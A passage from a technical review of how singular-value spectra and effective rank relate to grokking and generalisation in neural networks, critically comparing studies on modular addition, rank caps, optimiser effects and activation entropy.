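This threshold is too lenient to identify learned structure. A random 256 by 256 matrix has about 100 squared singular values above their average, which gives a threshold of 0.2. The best-fitting power law above that cut-off is about 0.16 away from these values, which is below the threshold, so the rule would classify the random matrix as heavy-tailed. The fixed cut-off also makes the rule depend on the size of the weights. If shrinking weights reduce n from 225 to 100, the first term rises from 0.13 to 0.20, so the rule's score can improve even if the fit does not.

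| Model | Parameters | Stopping epoch | Validation loss when stopped | Validation loss at epoch 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 9.60 million | 100 | 2.381 | 2.347 |
| T2 | 9.62 million | 100 | 2.436 | 2.403 |
| T3 | 19.20 million | 50 | 2.104 | 2.025 |

Stopping early cut training by between half and three quarters but left validation loss 1.4 to 3.9 per cent higher than at the end. That trade-off may be worthwhile, but it contradicts the claim that the models generalise best at the chosen epoch, because all three had a lower validation loss at epoch 205. For the two smaller models, the chosen epoch, 100, was also the first one measured after a gap of 44 epochs, so the score may have peaked anywhere in that gap.

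He et al. often found that a log-normal curve fitted the spectra better than a power law did. They kept the power law partly because earlier studies had used it, and tested for heavy tails by comparing it with an exponential curve, which is easier to outperform than a log-normal. In the largest model, the tail became lighter as validation loss continued to fall, with the fitted alpha rising from 2.44 at epoch 50 to 3.13 at epoch 200.

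## Modular addition: when does rank fall?

Stable rank and alpha can change while a language model trains without anyone knowing what the model learned at that moment. Addition modulo a prime avoids this problem because researchers know the algorithm that small transformers learn for it and can compare the spectrum with a known structure. On this task, low rank usually accompanies generalisation but does not reliably show when it begins, because most of the drop in rank comes before the onset of grokking or long after it, depending on the architecture.

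### Adding numbers on a circle

In addition modulo 113, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. It takes two numbers and an equals sign as input, and predicts the answer at the equals sign. It has 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and an MLP with 512 units, but no layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector in most transformers. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, all in a single batch, with weight decay that multiplied every weight by 0.999 per step. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but it generalised only after about 10,000 steps.

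The trained network places each number on several circles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, with w = 2πk/113, and the embedding matrix stores cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention and MLP layers combine these values for the two inputs into

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching sine. The output matrices then give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over the frequencies. The score is highest when c is the correct answer.

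A single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from the best wrong answer, which would score 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. Removing any one of the five from the network's output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent.

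### Why the solution has low rank

Each frequency needs only two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. The product of the unembedding and the MLP output matrix converts the activity of the 512 MLP units into 113 scores, so its rank could be as high as 113. For five frequencies it needs only ten directions, and Nanda and colleagues found that ten sines and cosines reproduce it with an error below 0.55 per cent of its norm. When they removed those ten directions from the MLP's activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing among the 113 answers would give.

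The embedding had six prominent frequencies and therefore about twelve strong directions. Twelve equally strong directions would give it an effective rank of 12, compared with more than 90 for a random matrix of the same size. However, the later layers made little use of the sixth frequency, which the embedding's spectrum alone would not reveal.

Low rank in all the matrices results from the algorithm and weight decay together. With the algorithm alone, the MLP output matrix could keep random content in directions that the unembedding ignores, since this wouldn't change the answers. Weight decay removes that content. Low rank also doesn't show which algorithm the network learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that networks can learn a different method for the same task, nicknamed "pizza", instead of the "clock" method above. The pizza method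 also starts by placing the numbers on circles.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

To find out when the network learned the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues tested it throughout training with the five frequencies removed from its output, and again with only those frequencies left. They divided training into three phases.

During memorisation, up to about step 1,400, the network fits its training data without using the five frequencies. During circuit formation, up to about step 9,400, its answers on the training data increasingly depend on them, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly change. During cleanup, up to about step 14,000, weight decay removes the memorised solution and the test loss suddenly falls. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which obscures the general one until cleanup.

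The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, so the singular values as a whole shrank fastest during cleanup. The embedding also became much more concentrated on a few frequencies then. Effective rank should therefore drop mainly during cleanup, thousands of steps after the circuit began to form. Such a drop would mark the removal of the memorised solution rather than the first appearance of the general one. The random starting weights could contribute little to it, because weight decay had almost erased them by then.

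### Four runs with different amounts of data

Yunis and colleagues tracked the singular values directly in a one-layer transformer based largely on Nanda and colleagues' network. They varied the weight decay and the share of all pairs used for training.

| Training data | Weight decay | Generalisation | Rank of the weight matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | None | None within the run | Stays high |
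| 30 per cent | 1.0 | Sudden, after memorisation | Falls with the validation loss |
| 70 per cent | None | Gradual | Falls |
| 90 per cent | None | Yes | Falls from the start of training |

They report that in the second run, the grokking run, validation loss dropped at the same time as all the weight matrices became low-rank. They acknowledge that low rank follows directly from the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found.

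The first run is a useful comparison because it never generalised and kept its high rank. But it also had no weight decay, and since weight decay lowers rank on its own, its absence could explain the high rank. The run with 90 per cent of the data is partial evidence against this, since its rank fell without any decay. The most direct way to separate the effects of weight decay and generalisation would be a run with strong decay that failed to generalise, but none of the four runs meets both conditions.

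The last run also generalised, even though its weight norm was much higher than the grokked network's, which suggests that generalising solutions need not be small. Many of its singular values were above 1, and the largest exceeded the largest in the grokked network, where most were close to zero. The grokked network had a low effective rank because weight decay had shrunk the smaller singular values close to zero. In the run with 90 per cent of the data, the smaller values remained, and the effective rank was low because the largest had grown well beyond them. Yunis and colleagues say that they do not understand precisely how low rank relates to generalisation, and that high-rank solutions might generalise as well.

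They also compared the singular vectors of neighbouring matrices. For each i, they computed the absolute cosine between the i-th singular vectors of the embedding and the first attention matrix, on the side where the two matrices meet. In the grokking run, alignment began early in training among vectors with mid-sized singular values and moved gradually to the top of the spectrum. This fits the idea that the circuit forms while the memorised solution still supplies the largest singular values, so someone who tracked only those values would notice the circuit late.

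### Rank at the grokking onset

In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, a preprint from July 2026, Truong disputes the claim that the two events coincide. Truong trained small MLPs with learned embeddings to add and multiply modulo 59. In each run, Truong held the total weight norm at a fixed multiple, between 1.00 and 1.40, of an unconstrained network's norm at grokking. Each multiple was tested with six random seeds, and training lasted 200,000 steps, far beyond the onset of grokking (defined here as 90 per cent test accuracy).

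Truong reports that the effective rank of the embedding at the onset was typically 3 to 5 times its final value, but the ratio was about 7 in the networks that grokked fastest (from about 50 to 7) and 2.5 in the slowest (from about 10 to 4). Truong computes effective rank by squaring the singular values before dividing them by their sum. For the spectrum (4, 1, 1, 1), this gives 1.84 instead of Roy and Vetterli's 3.17, so the figures are not comparable with those from most other studies. Truong found the same pattern with stable rank, though its value at the onset exceeded its final value by less.

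A random 59 by 128 matrix scores about 47 on this squared measure, so the fastest networks had passed 90 per cent test accuracy while their embeddings were still about as spread out as random ones. This is possible because 59 random vectors in 128 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so the next layer can use a linear map to compute any function of the number from them, including a cosine. In that case the new structure lies in the product of the embedding and the next layer, and the embedding need not change. Truong cites a similar result from AlQuabeh and colleagues, in which, with weak weight decay, the rank of the embedding stayed largely stable while the ranks of the next layer and of the product fell.

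In one of Truong's settings, the model generalised almost perfectly while its embedding kept a high rank. With the norm multiple at 1.00, test accuracy levelled off near 99 per cent, and the rank of the embedding fell only from 46 to 42. With the multiple at 1.05, the rank fell from 48 to 12, although the two settings looked almost the same at the onset.

Truong dates compression to the first step at which 90 per cent of the drop in rank after the onset is complete. This came about 18,000 steps after the onset for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, roughly twice as far into training as the onset itself. With stricter or looser cut-offs, the lag ranges from 0.65 to 1.46 times the onset time, but it always exceeds 10,000 steps. The norm multiple strongly affected when a network grokked (rank correlations of 0.85 for addition and 0.90 for multiplication) but had little consistent effect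 on when its rank finished falling.

Even the rank at the end of a run can be misleading if training stops too early. One MLP with low weight decay and no constraint on its norm grokked at a rank of about 22 and stayed there for a while. Its weight norm then roughly doubled and its rank fell to about 4, long after the network had generalised.

### The effect of layer normalisation

The gap is smaller in transformers. Truong trained a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation, using both fixed norms and ordinary weight decay. Its embedding rank at the onset was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value. The lag was still long, at about 27,000 steps or 0.63 times the onset time. Only 30 of 39 runs reached 90 per cent accuracy, and the onset ranged from 1,000 steps to more than 100,000 even with the same norm setting.

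Truong compared three networks trained with ordinary weight decay to find out what controls the gap. For each network, Truong reports in the preprint how much of the total fall in embedding rank had happened by the time grokking began.

| Network | Share of the fall complete at onset | Rank at onset divided by final rank |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without layer normalisation | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| MLP | 0.66 | 1.5 |
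| Transformer with layer normalisation | 0.25 | 3.2 |

The two transformers differ only in layer normalisation, which therefore appears to postpone most of the compression until after generalisation. The comparison used few seeds and at most 60,000 steps, and Truong treats the direction of the effect as more reliable than its size.

The reason for the effect is unclear. Layer normalisation makes a network insensitive to the overall scale of its inputs, which might let it answer correctly before its embedding has compressed. Truong specified a test of this explanation in advance, using a transformer that rescales the embedding vectors but has none of the other parts of layer normalisation. In this network, 90 per cent of the fall had happened by the onset, about the same as without any normalisation, so Truong rejected the explanation.

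These results weaken the objection to Yunis and colleagues. Yunis and colleagues largely followed Nanda and colleagues, whose network had no layer normalisation. In the closest equivalent that Truong tested, most of the compression was complete by the time the network grokked, so "coincides" is a fair rough description of that setting, though not of grokking in general.

The long lag in this network is also partly due to how Truong measures it. If 87 per cent of the fall is complete at the onset, completing 90 per cent of the remainder means reaching 98.7 per cent of the total. With layer normalisation, the same rule requires only 92.5 per cent. The lag therefore ends at a different share of the total fall in each network, and in the first network it measures only the slow last part of the fall. The time when each network reaches half of its total compression would be easier to compare.

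Other features of the network may change at different times than rank does. For example, some measures based on Fourier frequencies settle before the onset. Mehendale and Chopra also measured when rank falls, then limited rank during training, which tests more directly whether grokking depends on it.

### Brackets and commands

Modular arithmetic may be a special case because its solution has an unusually simple spectrum. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, studied two language-like tasks. In Dyck, a two-layer transformer trained on only 50 sequences reads 24 brackets and outputs the nesting depth at each position. In SCAN, a larger transformer trained on 2,048 examples translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Xu defines the onset of grokking as the first of three consecutive evaluations with at least 98 per cent test accuracy.

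For each query and key matrix, Xu tracked the difference between the two largest singular values. In the Dyck network, the three largest singular values of the first query matrix started at about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34, about as close together as in any random matrix of this size. By step 20,000, a single direction dominated the matrix. The three runs had grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu hypothesises that nearly equal singular values leave the main direction of the matrix unstable, and that the network generalises when one direction becomes dominant. The values at the start and at step 20,000 are consistent with this hypothesis, but they are equally consistent with the gap opening mostly after generalisation began, which is also when rank mostly changed in several of Truong's networks.

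Xu also examined the path the weights took during training by subtracting the initial weights from every saved copy and stacking the differences into a new matrix. The largest singular value of this matrix measures how much of the movement lay along one direction. In one Dyck run, the share of movement along that direction peaked at step 600, well before the network grokked at step 2,900, and then fell from about 87 to 52 per cent. In SCAN, the share kept rising through the onset of grokking and afterwards. This spectrum describes the path of the weights rather than the weights at one moment, so it is not a measure of rank in the usual sense. But here too, the timing of the spectral change relative to grokking depends on the task.

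### Collapse after grokking

A network that has grokked may later lose the ability to generalise, which Prakash and Martin (2026) call anti-grokking in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained an MLP on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50 per cent, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. A one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113 also deteriorated after long training.

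Alpha was the main warning sign in an earlier version, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025). It fell below 2 in the digit network, which matches a theory in which 2 is the best value and anything lower indicates overfitting. The paper describes this drop as an early sign of collapse that other measures don't provide, but the newer results support a weaker claim.

| Network | Measure | Before grokking | Near peak accuracy | After collapse |
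|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit MLP | Average alpha | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Addition transformer | Average alpha | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Addition transformer | Average test accuracy | 40 per cent | 97 per cent | 68 per cent |

In the addition transformer, alpha rose during the collapse and returned almost to its value before grokking. An alpha near 4 could therefore mean either that the network has not yet generalised or that it no longer does. In the digit network, alpha fell below 2, but Prakash and Martin say in one passage that this happened just after test accuracy dropped, and in another they call it an early warning. A signal that follows the drop could still help someone without test data, but it would not predict the drop. The abstract also exaggerates the collapse by saying that accuracy went "back to chance". Neither network's accuracy fell to chance, which is 10 per cent for digits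 and below 1 per cent for addition modulo 113.

Prakash and Martin now treat alpha as a secondary signal and rely mainly on what they call correlation traps. They find these by shuffling the entries of a weight matrix and looking for singular values beyond the Marchenko-Pastur range. An outlier that remains after shuffling suggests that a few weights are extremely large. In both networks, they found no traps before or at peak accuracy. After the collapse, the addition transformer had about five per matrix.

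This is a much cleaner separation than alpha provides, but traps do not reliably indicate how serious the problem is. Digit networks trained with weight decay also developed traps, although their accuracy declined only slightly. The largest absolute weight in each matrix might work too, and it is simpler because it does not require computing singular values. An entry of size w guarantees a singular value of at least w, and this measure would have revealed the first-layer weight that had reached −14.8 in the collapsed digit network.

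Prakash and Martin's claim that other measures miss the collapse is also doubtful. They compared their signals with the weight norm, the share of inactive units, an entropy of the weights and the network's sensitivity to losing a tenth of its weights, and concluded that none of these identified the collapse unambiguously. But in a digit run with smaller starting weights, the average weight norm rose from 16.8 during the grokking phase to 27.6 during the collapse. The norm can also rise without a collapse, but this increase would have been a reason to check the network.

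Prakash and Martin also measured how much of the addition transformer's embedding lay on the network's three main frequencies, so the collapse can be compared with the known algorithm. Their reported shares add up to 28 per cent at a checkpoint with 13 per cent test accuracy, 89 per cent at full accuracy, and 12 per cent after accuracy had fallen to 60 per cent.

The first figure fits Nanda and colleagues' account, in which the circuit starts to form before test accuracy rises. The last figure is harder to interpret in terms of rank, because the embedding may have gained many new directions, or a few input numbers may have gained very large embedding vectors. A single very large vector spreads evenly over all the frequencies, but it adds only one direction and lowers the effective rank. The embedding's full singular value spectrum would distinguish the two cases.

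## Modular addition: does falling rank cause generalisation?

If rank falls at about the time a network generalises, the fall could be a cause of generalisation, a consequence of it, or a separate effect of weight decay. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* suggests it is a cause. On this account, the network first memorises its training data, and weight decay then lowers the rank of the weights, which pushes the network towards a general solution. If so, a network that starts with low rank should generalise sooner. Mehendale and Chopra measured when rank falls and then tested this prediction.

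### Timing across 30 random seeds

Their transformer follows Nanda and colleagues' design and learns addition modulo 97 from 30 per cent of the 9,409 possible pairs. They developed their timing measure on runs from 15 random seeds, then trained 15 more to check it. All 30 runs memorised the training pairs almost at once, and 29 grokked within the 25,000 steps allowed. The last of these took more than three times as many steps to grok as the first.

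The effective rank of the MLP input matrix first dropped to about 60 per cent of its starting value as weight decay erased the random starting weights. This happened whether or not the network later grokked, so Mehendale and Chopra measured compression only from step 4,000. A second, sharper fall was steepest about 900 steps (±500) after the onset, whether the network grokked early or late. If this fall had followed memorisation, it would have come at about the same step in every run. The average lag was 850 steps in the held-out seeds, close to the 964 in the original seeds. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a different network, where the rank of the layer after the embedding dropped early, levelled off, and declined again as the network grokked.

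However, the second fall in rank began about 1,900 steps before the onset of generalisation on average, when test accuracy was around 34 per cent, and it was 37 per cent complete by the onset. The order of the two therefore depends on the accuracy threshold used to define the onset. If the threshold were 50 per cent, the fall would have started first in 25 of the 29 runs. But accuracy had already passed 10 per cent in 28 runs when the fall began, so the fall is unlikely to have started the rise in accuracy.

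### Networks that memorise without grokking

Yunis and colleagues had no run with strong weight decay that failed to generalise, but Mehendale and Chopra have one, the seed that did not grok. The effective rank of its MLP input matrix fell by 15 per cent from step 4,000 to the end of training, compared with about 60 per cent in the runs that grokked. Six other runs, with a third or a tenth of the usual weight decay, also memorised without grokking, and their rank fell by 17 to 23 per cent. Part of that fall may come from the starting weights, which could still have been shrinking. At a tenth of the usual decay, a weight that nothing else changes still has two thirds of its original size at step 4,000.

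One failed run with full weight decay is weak evidence, but the other seeds allow a further comparison. At step 12,500, all 30 had trained for the same time with the same weight decay, but only 20 had grokked. In those 20, about 32 directions held 99 per cent of the sum of squared singular values in the MLP input matrix. The nine that grokked later needed 72 directions, and the one that never did needed 86. At step 5,000, before any had grokked, the seeds looked similar. Weight decay and training time cannot explain this difference, so the extra compression must be linked to grokking.

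Mehendale and Chopra also trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 128 units, each of which squares its input. They used a squared-error loss and, per step, a hundredth of the transformer's weight decay. In all 45 runs, which covered addition modulo 97 and 113 and multiplication modulo 97, the MLP's effective rank began to fall only after the onset. On addition modulo 97, it fell by an average of 10.5 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent in networks trained on randomly shuffled answers. With ten times the usual weight decay, the MLP still generalised perfectly, but its rank fell by only 0.5 per cent after the onset, so generalisation in this network doesn't require falling rank.

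### Why other measurements give longer lags

Truong found that rank took 17,000 to 27,000 steps after the onset to settle, far longer than the 900 steps here. The two measurements are of different points on the curve. If the gap between the current and final rank halves every 5,000 steps, the fall is steepest at the start but takes 16,600 steps to be 90 per cent complete. Mehendale and Chopra also stopped training their transformers at step 25,000, so they could not have seen a lag of 27,000 steps.

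The two studies roughly agree where they measure the same thing. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, 78 per cent of the total fall in the embedding's effective rank came before the onset. Truong reports 87 per cent for a similar transformer, using a slightly different definition of effective rank. Both figures include the fading of the random starting weights, which is unrelated to grokking. Excluding that early fading lowers the share for the MLP input matrix from 68 to 37 per cent. Truong's 87 per cent therefore probably overstates how much of the relevant compression has happened by the time a network groks.

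### Limiting rank from the start

To cap the rank of a matrix W at r, Mehendale and Chopra replaced it with a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. The product cannot have a rank above r. But splitting a matrix into two factors changes training even if r is large enough to impose no limit. Weight decay now acts on A and B separately. To produce a singular value σ, the factors need strengths a and b with ab = σ, and

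a² + b² ≥ 2ab = 2σ.

The decay therefore penalises the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm, instead of the sum of their squares. This penalises small singular values relatively more heavily. Each factor's growth also depends on the size of the other, as in Saxe and colleagues' linear network with two matrices.

The right comparison for a capped network is therefore a factorised network of full rank. In the MLP, factorisation sped up grokking and the cap slowed it down. A factorised MLP of full rank grokked at about step 1,700, one with a cap of 32 at about step 4,100, and an ordinary MLP at about step 12,500. Without the full-rank control, low rank would seem to make grokking three times faster.

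In the transformer, factorisation delays grokking instead. The table shows the results of five runs per setting, with the average onset of grokking among the runs where it occurred.

| Highest rank allowed | MLP input matrix: runs that grokked | Average onset | Embedding: runs that grokked | Average onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (no limit) | 5 | 14,100 | 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 | 14,350 | 1 | 15,750 |
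| 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 4 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 | 16,417 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 12,500 | 0 | – |

The finished solution needs about 13 directions in the MLP input matrix and 8 in the embedding, so most of these caps are high enough to allow it. But no cap of 16 or more on the MLP input matrix made grokking start earlier on average, and capping the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking.

These results count against the idea that low rank by itself speeds up generalisation, but they are imprecise. For the cap of 32 on the MLP input matrix, the difference from the control has a standard error of about 3,000 steps, so a moderate speed-up could have gone unnoticed. The averages also omit runs that failed. For the embedding, four runs failed with a cap of 32 but only one with the tighter cap of 24, which suggests chance played a large part. The embedding control took 18,050 steps on average, so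 some of the failed runs might have grokked with more training.

A cap also differs from the compression that accompanies grokking, because it restricts the network before training has found the useful directions. During grokking, the network loses directions after it has begun to build a general solution. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that discarding the memorised solution at the right moment helps. Testing whether the transformer needs compression at all would require stopping its rank from falling, which Mehendale and Chopra did not try.

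Low-rank pressure does produce generalisation in some other problems. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) finds that a nuclear-norm penalty leads to grokking in low-rank matrix factorisation, while ordinary weight decay alone does not. In that problem the target is a low-rank matrix, so with enough data low rank can single out the right answer. Low rank is not enough in modular addition, because most low-rank embeddings don't place the numbers on circles.

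*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) comes closer to contradicting Mehendale and Chopra. In preliminary experiments on modular addition, a decay rule resembling a nuclear-norm penalty rapidly lowered the effective rank of the query and key matrices and made grokking faster. But this transformer normalises its queries and keys, so rescaling those matrices does not change its output. Ordinary weight decay only rescales them, so it can't alter the shape of their spectra once the training gradient has vanished. The new rule subtracts roughly the same amount from every singular value and so keeps changing the network. That continued change may explain the speed-up, with low rank as a by-product.

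The choice of matrices also makes the result hard to interpret. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, the query matrix has rank 4 even in runs that never grok. The network outputs its answer at the equals sign, so each of the four heads needs only one query vector.

### Counting directions by accuracy and by outputs

Researchers often measure how many directions a solution needs by keeping only the k largest singular values of a matrix and lowering k until test accuracy drops. Mehendale and Chopra show that the smallest k that preserves accuracy can fall even when the network still depends on as many directions as before.

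Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score. The margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong score. If removing some directions changes each score by at most e, the prediction cannot change while the margin is greater than 2e. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, the MLP's median margin grew from 0.105 to 0.470. At the median, each score could therefore change by up to about 0.235 without changing the prediction, compared with about 0.05 before, so more directions could be removed without affecting accuracy. As expected, the number of directions needed to keep 99 per cent of the accuracy fell from 110 to 65 out of 128.

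Mehendale and Chopra therefore also counted the directions needed to keep all the outputs within 10 per cent of their original values. By this measure, the MLP never depended on only a few directions. The count stayed at about 122 through the same period and ended at 127, compared with 116 for an untrained network and 123 for one trained on shuffled answers.

The 10 per cent limit partly explains why the count is so high. The training target is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other 96, so it is spread equally over 97 Fourier components. Leaving out even one frequency removes two of these components and changes the outputs by √(2/97), or about 14 per cent, which exceeds the limit. The output count therefore includes directions that help the network match its targets but are not needed to pick the right answer.

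In the transformer, the number of directions needed to preserve the outputs is almost the same as the number needed to preserve accuracy. Three thousand steps before the onset, each of the four matrices examined needed between 27 and 53 directions to preserve the outputs. By the end of training, 8 to 13 were enough. Keeping the same number of random directions left at most 12.5 per cent accuracy, so it also matters which directions are kept. In networks that never grokked, the number needed fell slowly and was still two to nine times as high.

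In the MLP input, MLP output and unembedding matrices, this narrowing was halfway complete 740 to 960 steps before the onset. The embedding narrowed later, around the onset. Using Nanda and colleagues' tests, Mehendale and Chopra found that the general circuit had formed by then. With only the circuit's frequencies kept, the training loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before the onset. The memorised solution disappeared about 1,000 steps later, as the matrices narrowed. This matches the order of circuit formation and cleanup that Nanda and colleagues described.

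The effective rank of the MLP input matrix fell fastest about 1,800 steps after the output count had reached its halfway point. Weight decay may explain much of this delay. At a decay of 0.1 per cent per step, a direction that the network has stopped using takes about 700 steps to lose half its strength and 2,300 to lose nine tenths. If so, halving the weight decay should double the delay, which would be easy to test.

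### Compression caused by the optimiser

The MLP's late compression has a different cause. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, its effective rank fell from 114 to 104 because its strong directions grew, not because its weak ones shrank. Its largest singular value nearly doubled, from 112 to 218. The 65 strongest directions grew by about half overall, and the other 63 barely changed.

During the same period, the number of directions needed for accuracy rose from 65 to 89, even as effective rank fell. The squared activation explains this. If a hidden unit receives h from the strong directions and g from the weak ones, removing the weak ones changes its activation by

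(h + g)² − h² = 2hg + g².

As h grows, the same g makes a larger difference. The margin grew too slowly to compensate. Keeping only the top 65 directions preserved 99 per cent of the accuracy at step 20,000, but only 58 per cent at the end.

Mehendale and Chopra traced the growth to a detail of AdamW. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient and v of its square, and changes the weight by

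learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant, here 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v normally keeps updates at a similar size even when gradients are small. By step 20,000, however, the gradients were so tiny that √v was below ε for 87 per cent of the weights. AdamW then behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.001/10⁻⁸, or 100,000. At that rate, even tiny gradients can make the strong directions grow.

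They confirmed this by continuing three runs from step 20,000 with different settings.

| Optimiser | Effective learning rate | Largest singular value at the end | Effective rank at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 85 | 117.8 |
| Gradient descent | 1,000 | 85 | 117.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 100,000 | 203 | 104.8 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 100,000 | 216 | 103.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁹ | up to 1,000,000 | 318 | 94.7 |

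These runs started from an average effective rank of 115.1, and test accuracy stayed at 100 per cent in all of them. So the size of ε, which few people adjust, determined whether rank rose or fell in a network that had already generalised.

### An intervention on activations

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, give falling dimensionality a larger role. They conclude that a collapse of spectral entropy, not growth in the weight norm, is the main driver of the delay before grokking. (The lead author also wrote the later study of how long rank takes to settle.)

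They compute entropy from activations rather than from a weight matrix. They pass 512 training examples through a one-layer transformer, record the 128-dimensional vectors that reach the output layer, and compute the covariance matrix of these vectors. Its eigenvalues give the variance along each principal direction. They take the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of the total variance and divide it by log 128. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, this normalised entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99 per cent, which corresponds to a drop in effective rank from about 44 to 19.

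The average entropy at the onset of generalisation was 0.609, with individual runs ranging from 0.584 to 0.654. Truong and colleagues describe 0.609 as a threshold that every run crosses before generalising, but a run that grokked at 0.654 had not yet crossed it. They also report that the collapse came 1,020 steps before the onset on average, but they dated the collapse by a separate rule, the first drop of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps.

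To test whether the collapse matters, they mixed each activation vector with 10 per cent of another example's vector and trained the network on both the original and the mixed versions. This delayed the average onset of grokking from step 14,360 to step 19,420. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of ordinary runs, 28 of 30 runs grokked, at step 22,664 on average. They infer that the entropy, not the weight norm, accounts for the delay.

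However, mixing can affect the entropy only by changing what the network learns. If two examples are unrelated, the covariance of 0.9 times one vector plus 0.1 times the other is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 times the original covariance. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so the mixing itself leaves the entropy unchanged. Contaminated examples could also slow learning for reasons other than entropy. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out such side effects, and they don't claim to have fully established causation. They also had no runs that rescaled the weights without mixing, which would show how much of the longer delay came from the rescaling.

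They report that mixing kept the entropy from falling below the threshold of 0.609, yet all ten mixed runs without rescaling eventually grokked. If the entropy stayed above the threshold, grokking does not require crossing it. If the entropy crossed it later, mixing delayed both the crossing and grokking, which does not show that one caused the other. A collapse in entropy is not sufficient for grokking either. In an MLP trained on addition modulo 41, the entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but test accuracy remained near zero for 80,000 steps.

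The two studies do not conflict on timing, because activations can narrow before weights do. If a matrix W receives inputs with covariance C, its outputs have covariance WCWᵀ, so the outputs can concentrate in fewer directions when the inputs do, even if W has not changed. Weight decay then removes the unused directions from W over the following steps. Activations can therefore narrow about 1,000 steps before the onset while the rank of a weight matrix falls fastest 900 steps after it. Mehendale and Chopra's output counts, which also depend on a matrix's inputs, fell mostly before the onset too.

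To test causation, Mehendale and Chopra lowered the rank of weights and found no clear benefit, while Truong and colleagues disturbed activations and found a delay with several possible explanations. A more direct test would reward high activation entropy during training and compare the delay with that from an equally strong disturbance that does not change entropy. Recording the weight spectra in the same runs would also show whether the weights still compress when the activations cannot.

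## How data, weight decay and the optimiser move singular values

In the modular-addition experiments, a small constant in AdamW determined whether effective rank rose or fell in networks that had already generalised. Other training choices have comparable effects in ordinary networks. Weight decay lowers effective rank, the Muon optimiser raises it, random labels keep it high, and cutting the learning rate can change a spectrum abruptly. Researchers need to rule out these causes before interpreting a spectral change as a phase of learning.

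### Four ordinary tasks

Besides their grokking runs, Yunis and colleagues tracked the weight matrices of four larger networks. VGG-16, a convolutional network, classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A UNet generated images of handwritten digits, an LSTM (a recurrent network) transcribed recorded speech, and a transformer modelled the Wikipedia text of Wikitext-103. The team took most training settings from earlier work so that the results would reflect common practice. Yunis revisited these experiments and added some new ones in his 2026 doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*.

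In all four networks, effective rank declined during training in nearly every matrix, though by different amounts. The largest singular values grew fastest, which made the spectra less even. The decline came without the sudden generalisation seen in grokking. Since effective rank fell in almost every matrix of networks as different as a speech recogniser and an image generator, we can infer little from it about what either network is learning at a given moment.

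The faster growth of large singular values resembles that in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, but their theory assumes that the layers are aligned. Yunis and colleagues checked for alignment by comparing the singular vectors of neighbouring matrices rank by rank, as in their grokking runs, and averaging the absolute cosines over the ten strongest directions. This average would be 1 for perfectly aligned layers and about 0.035 for unrelated directions in a 512-dimensional space.

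The layers were not aligned at the start. Weak alignment appeared among the top directions soon after training began, then became more diffuse. In the transformer, the clearest alignment was between query and key matrices. This fits the linear theory, which is most likely to hold there because a head multiplies the two matrices with no nonlinear function in between.

The score can miss some kinds of alignment. If the strongest output direction of one matrix feeds the second-strongest input direction of the next, and the second feeds the first, both equal-rank cosines are zero even though the directions align perfectly. Yunis and colleagues computed the cosines between all pairs of directions but focused on equal ranks because they saw most of the structure there. They also concede that comparing directions across a nonlinear function may not capture how signals pass through it. Still, the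 theory's explanation for the unequal growth does not apply to these networks as it stands, and neither does its interpretation of each rising singular value as one pattern in the data.

### Why weight decay favours a few strong directions

Weight decay alone shrinks all singular values by the same factor, so it leaves effective rank unchanged. Effective rank falls only because the gradient rebuilds some singular directions while others decay.

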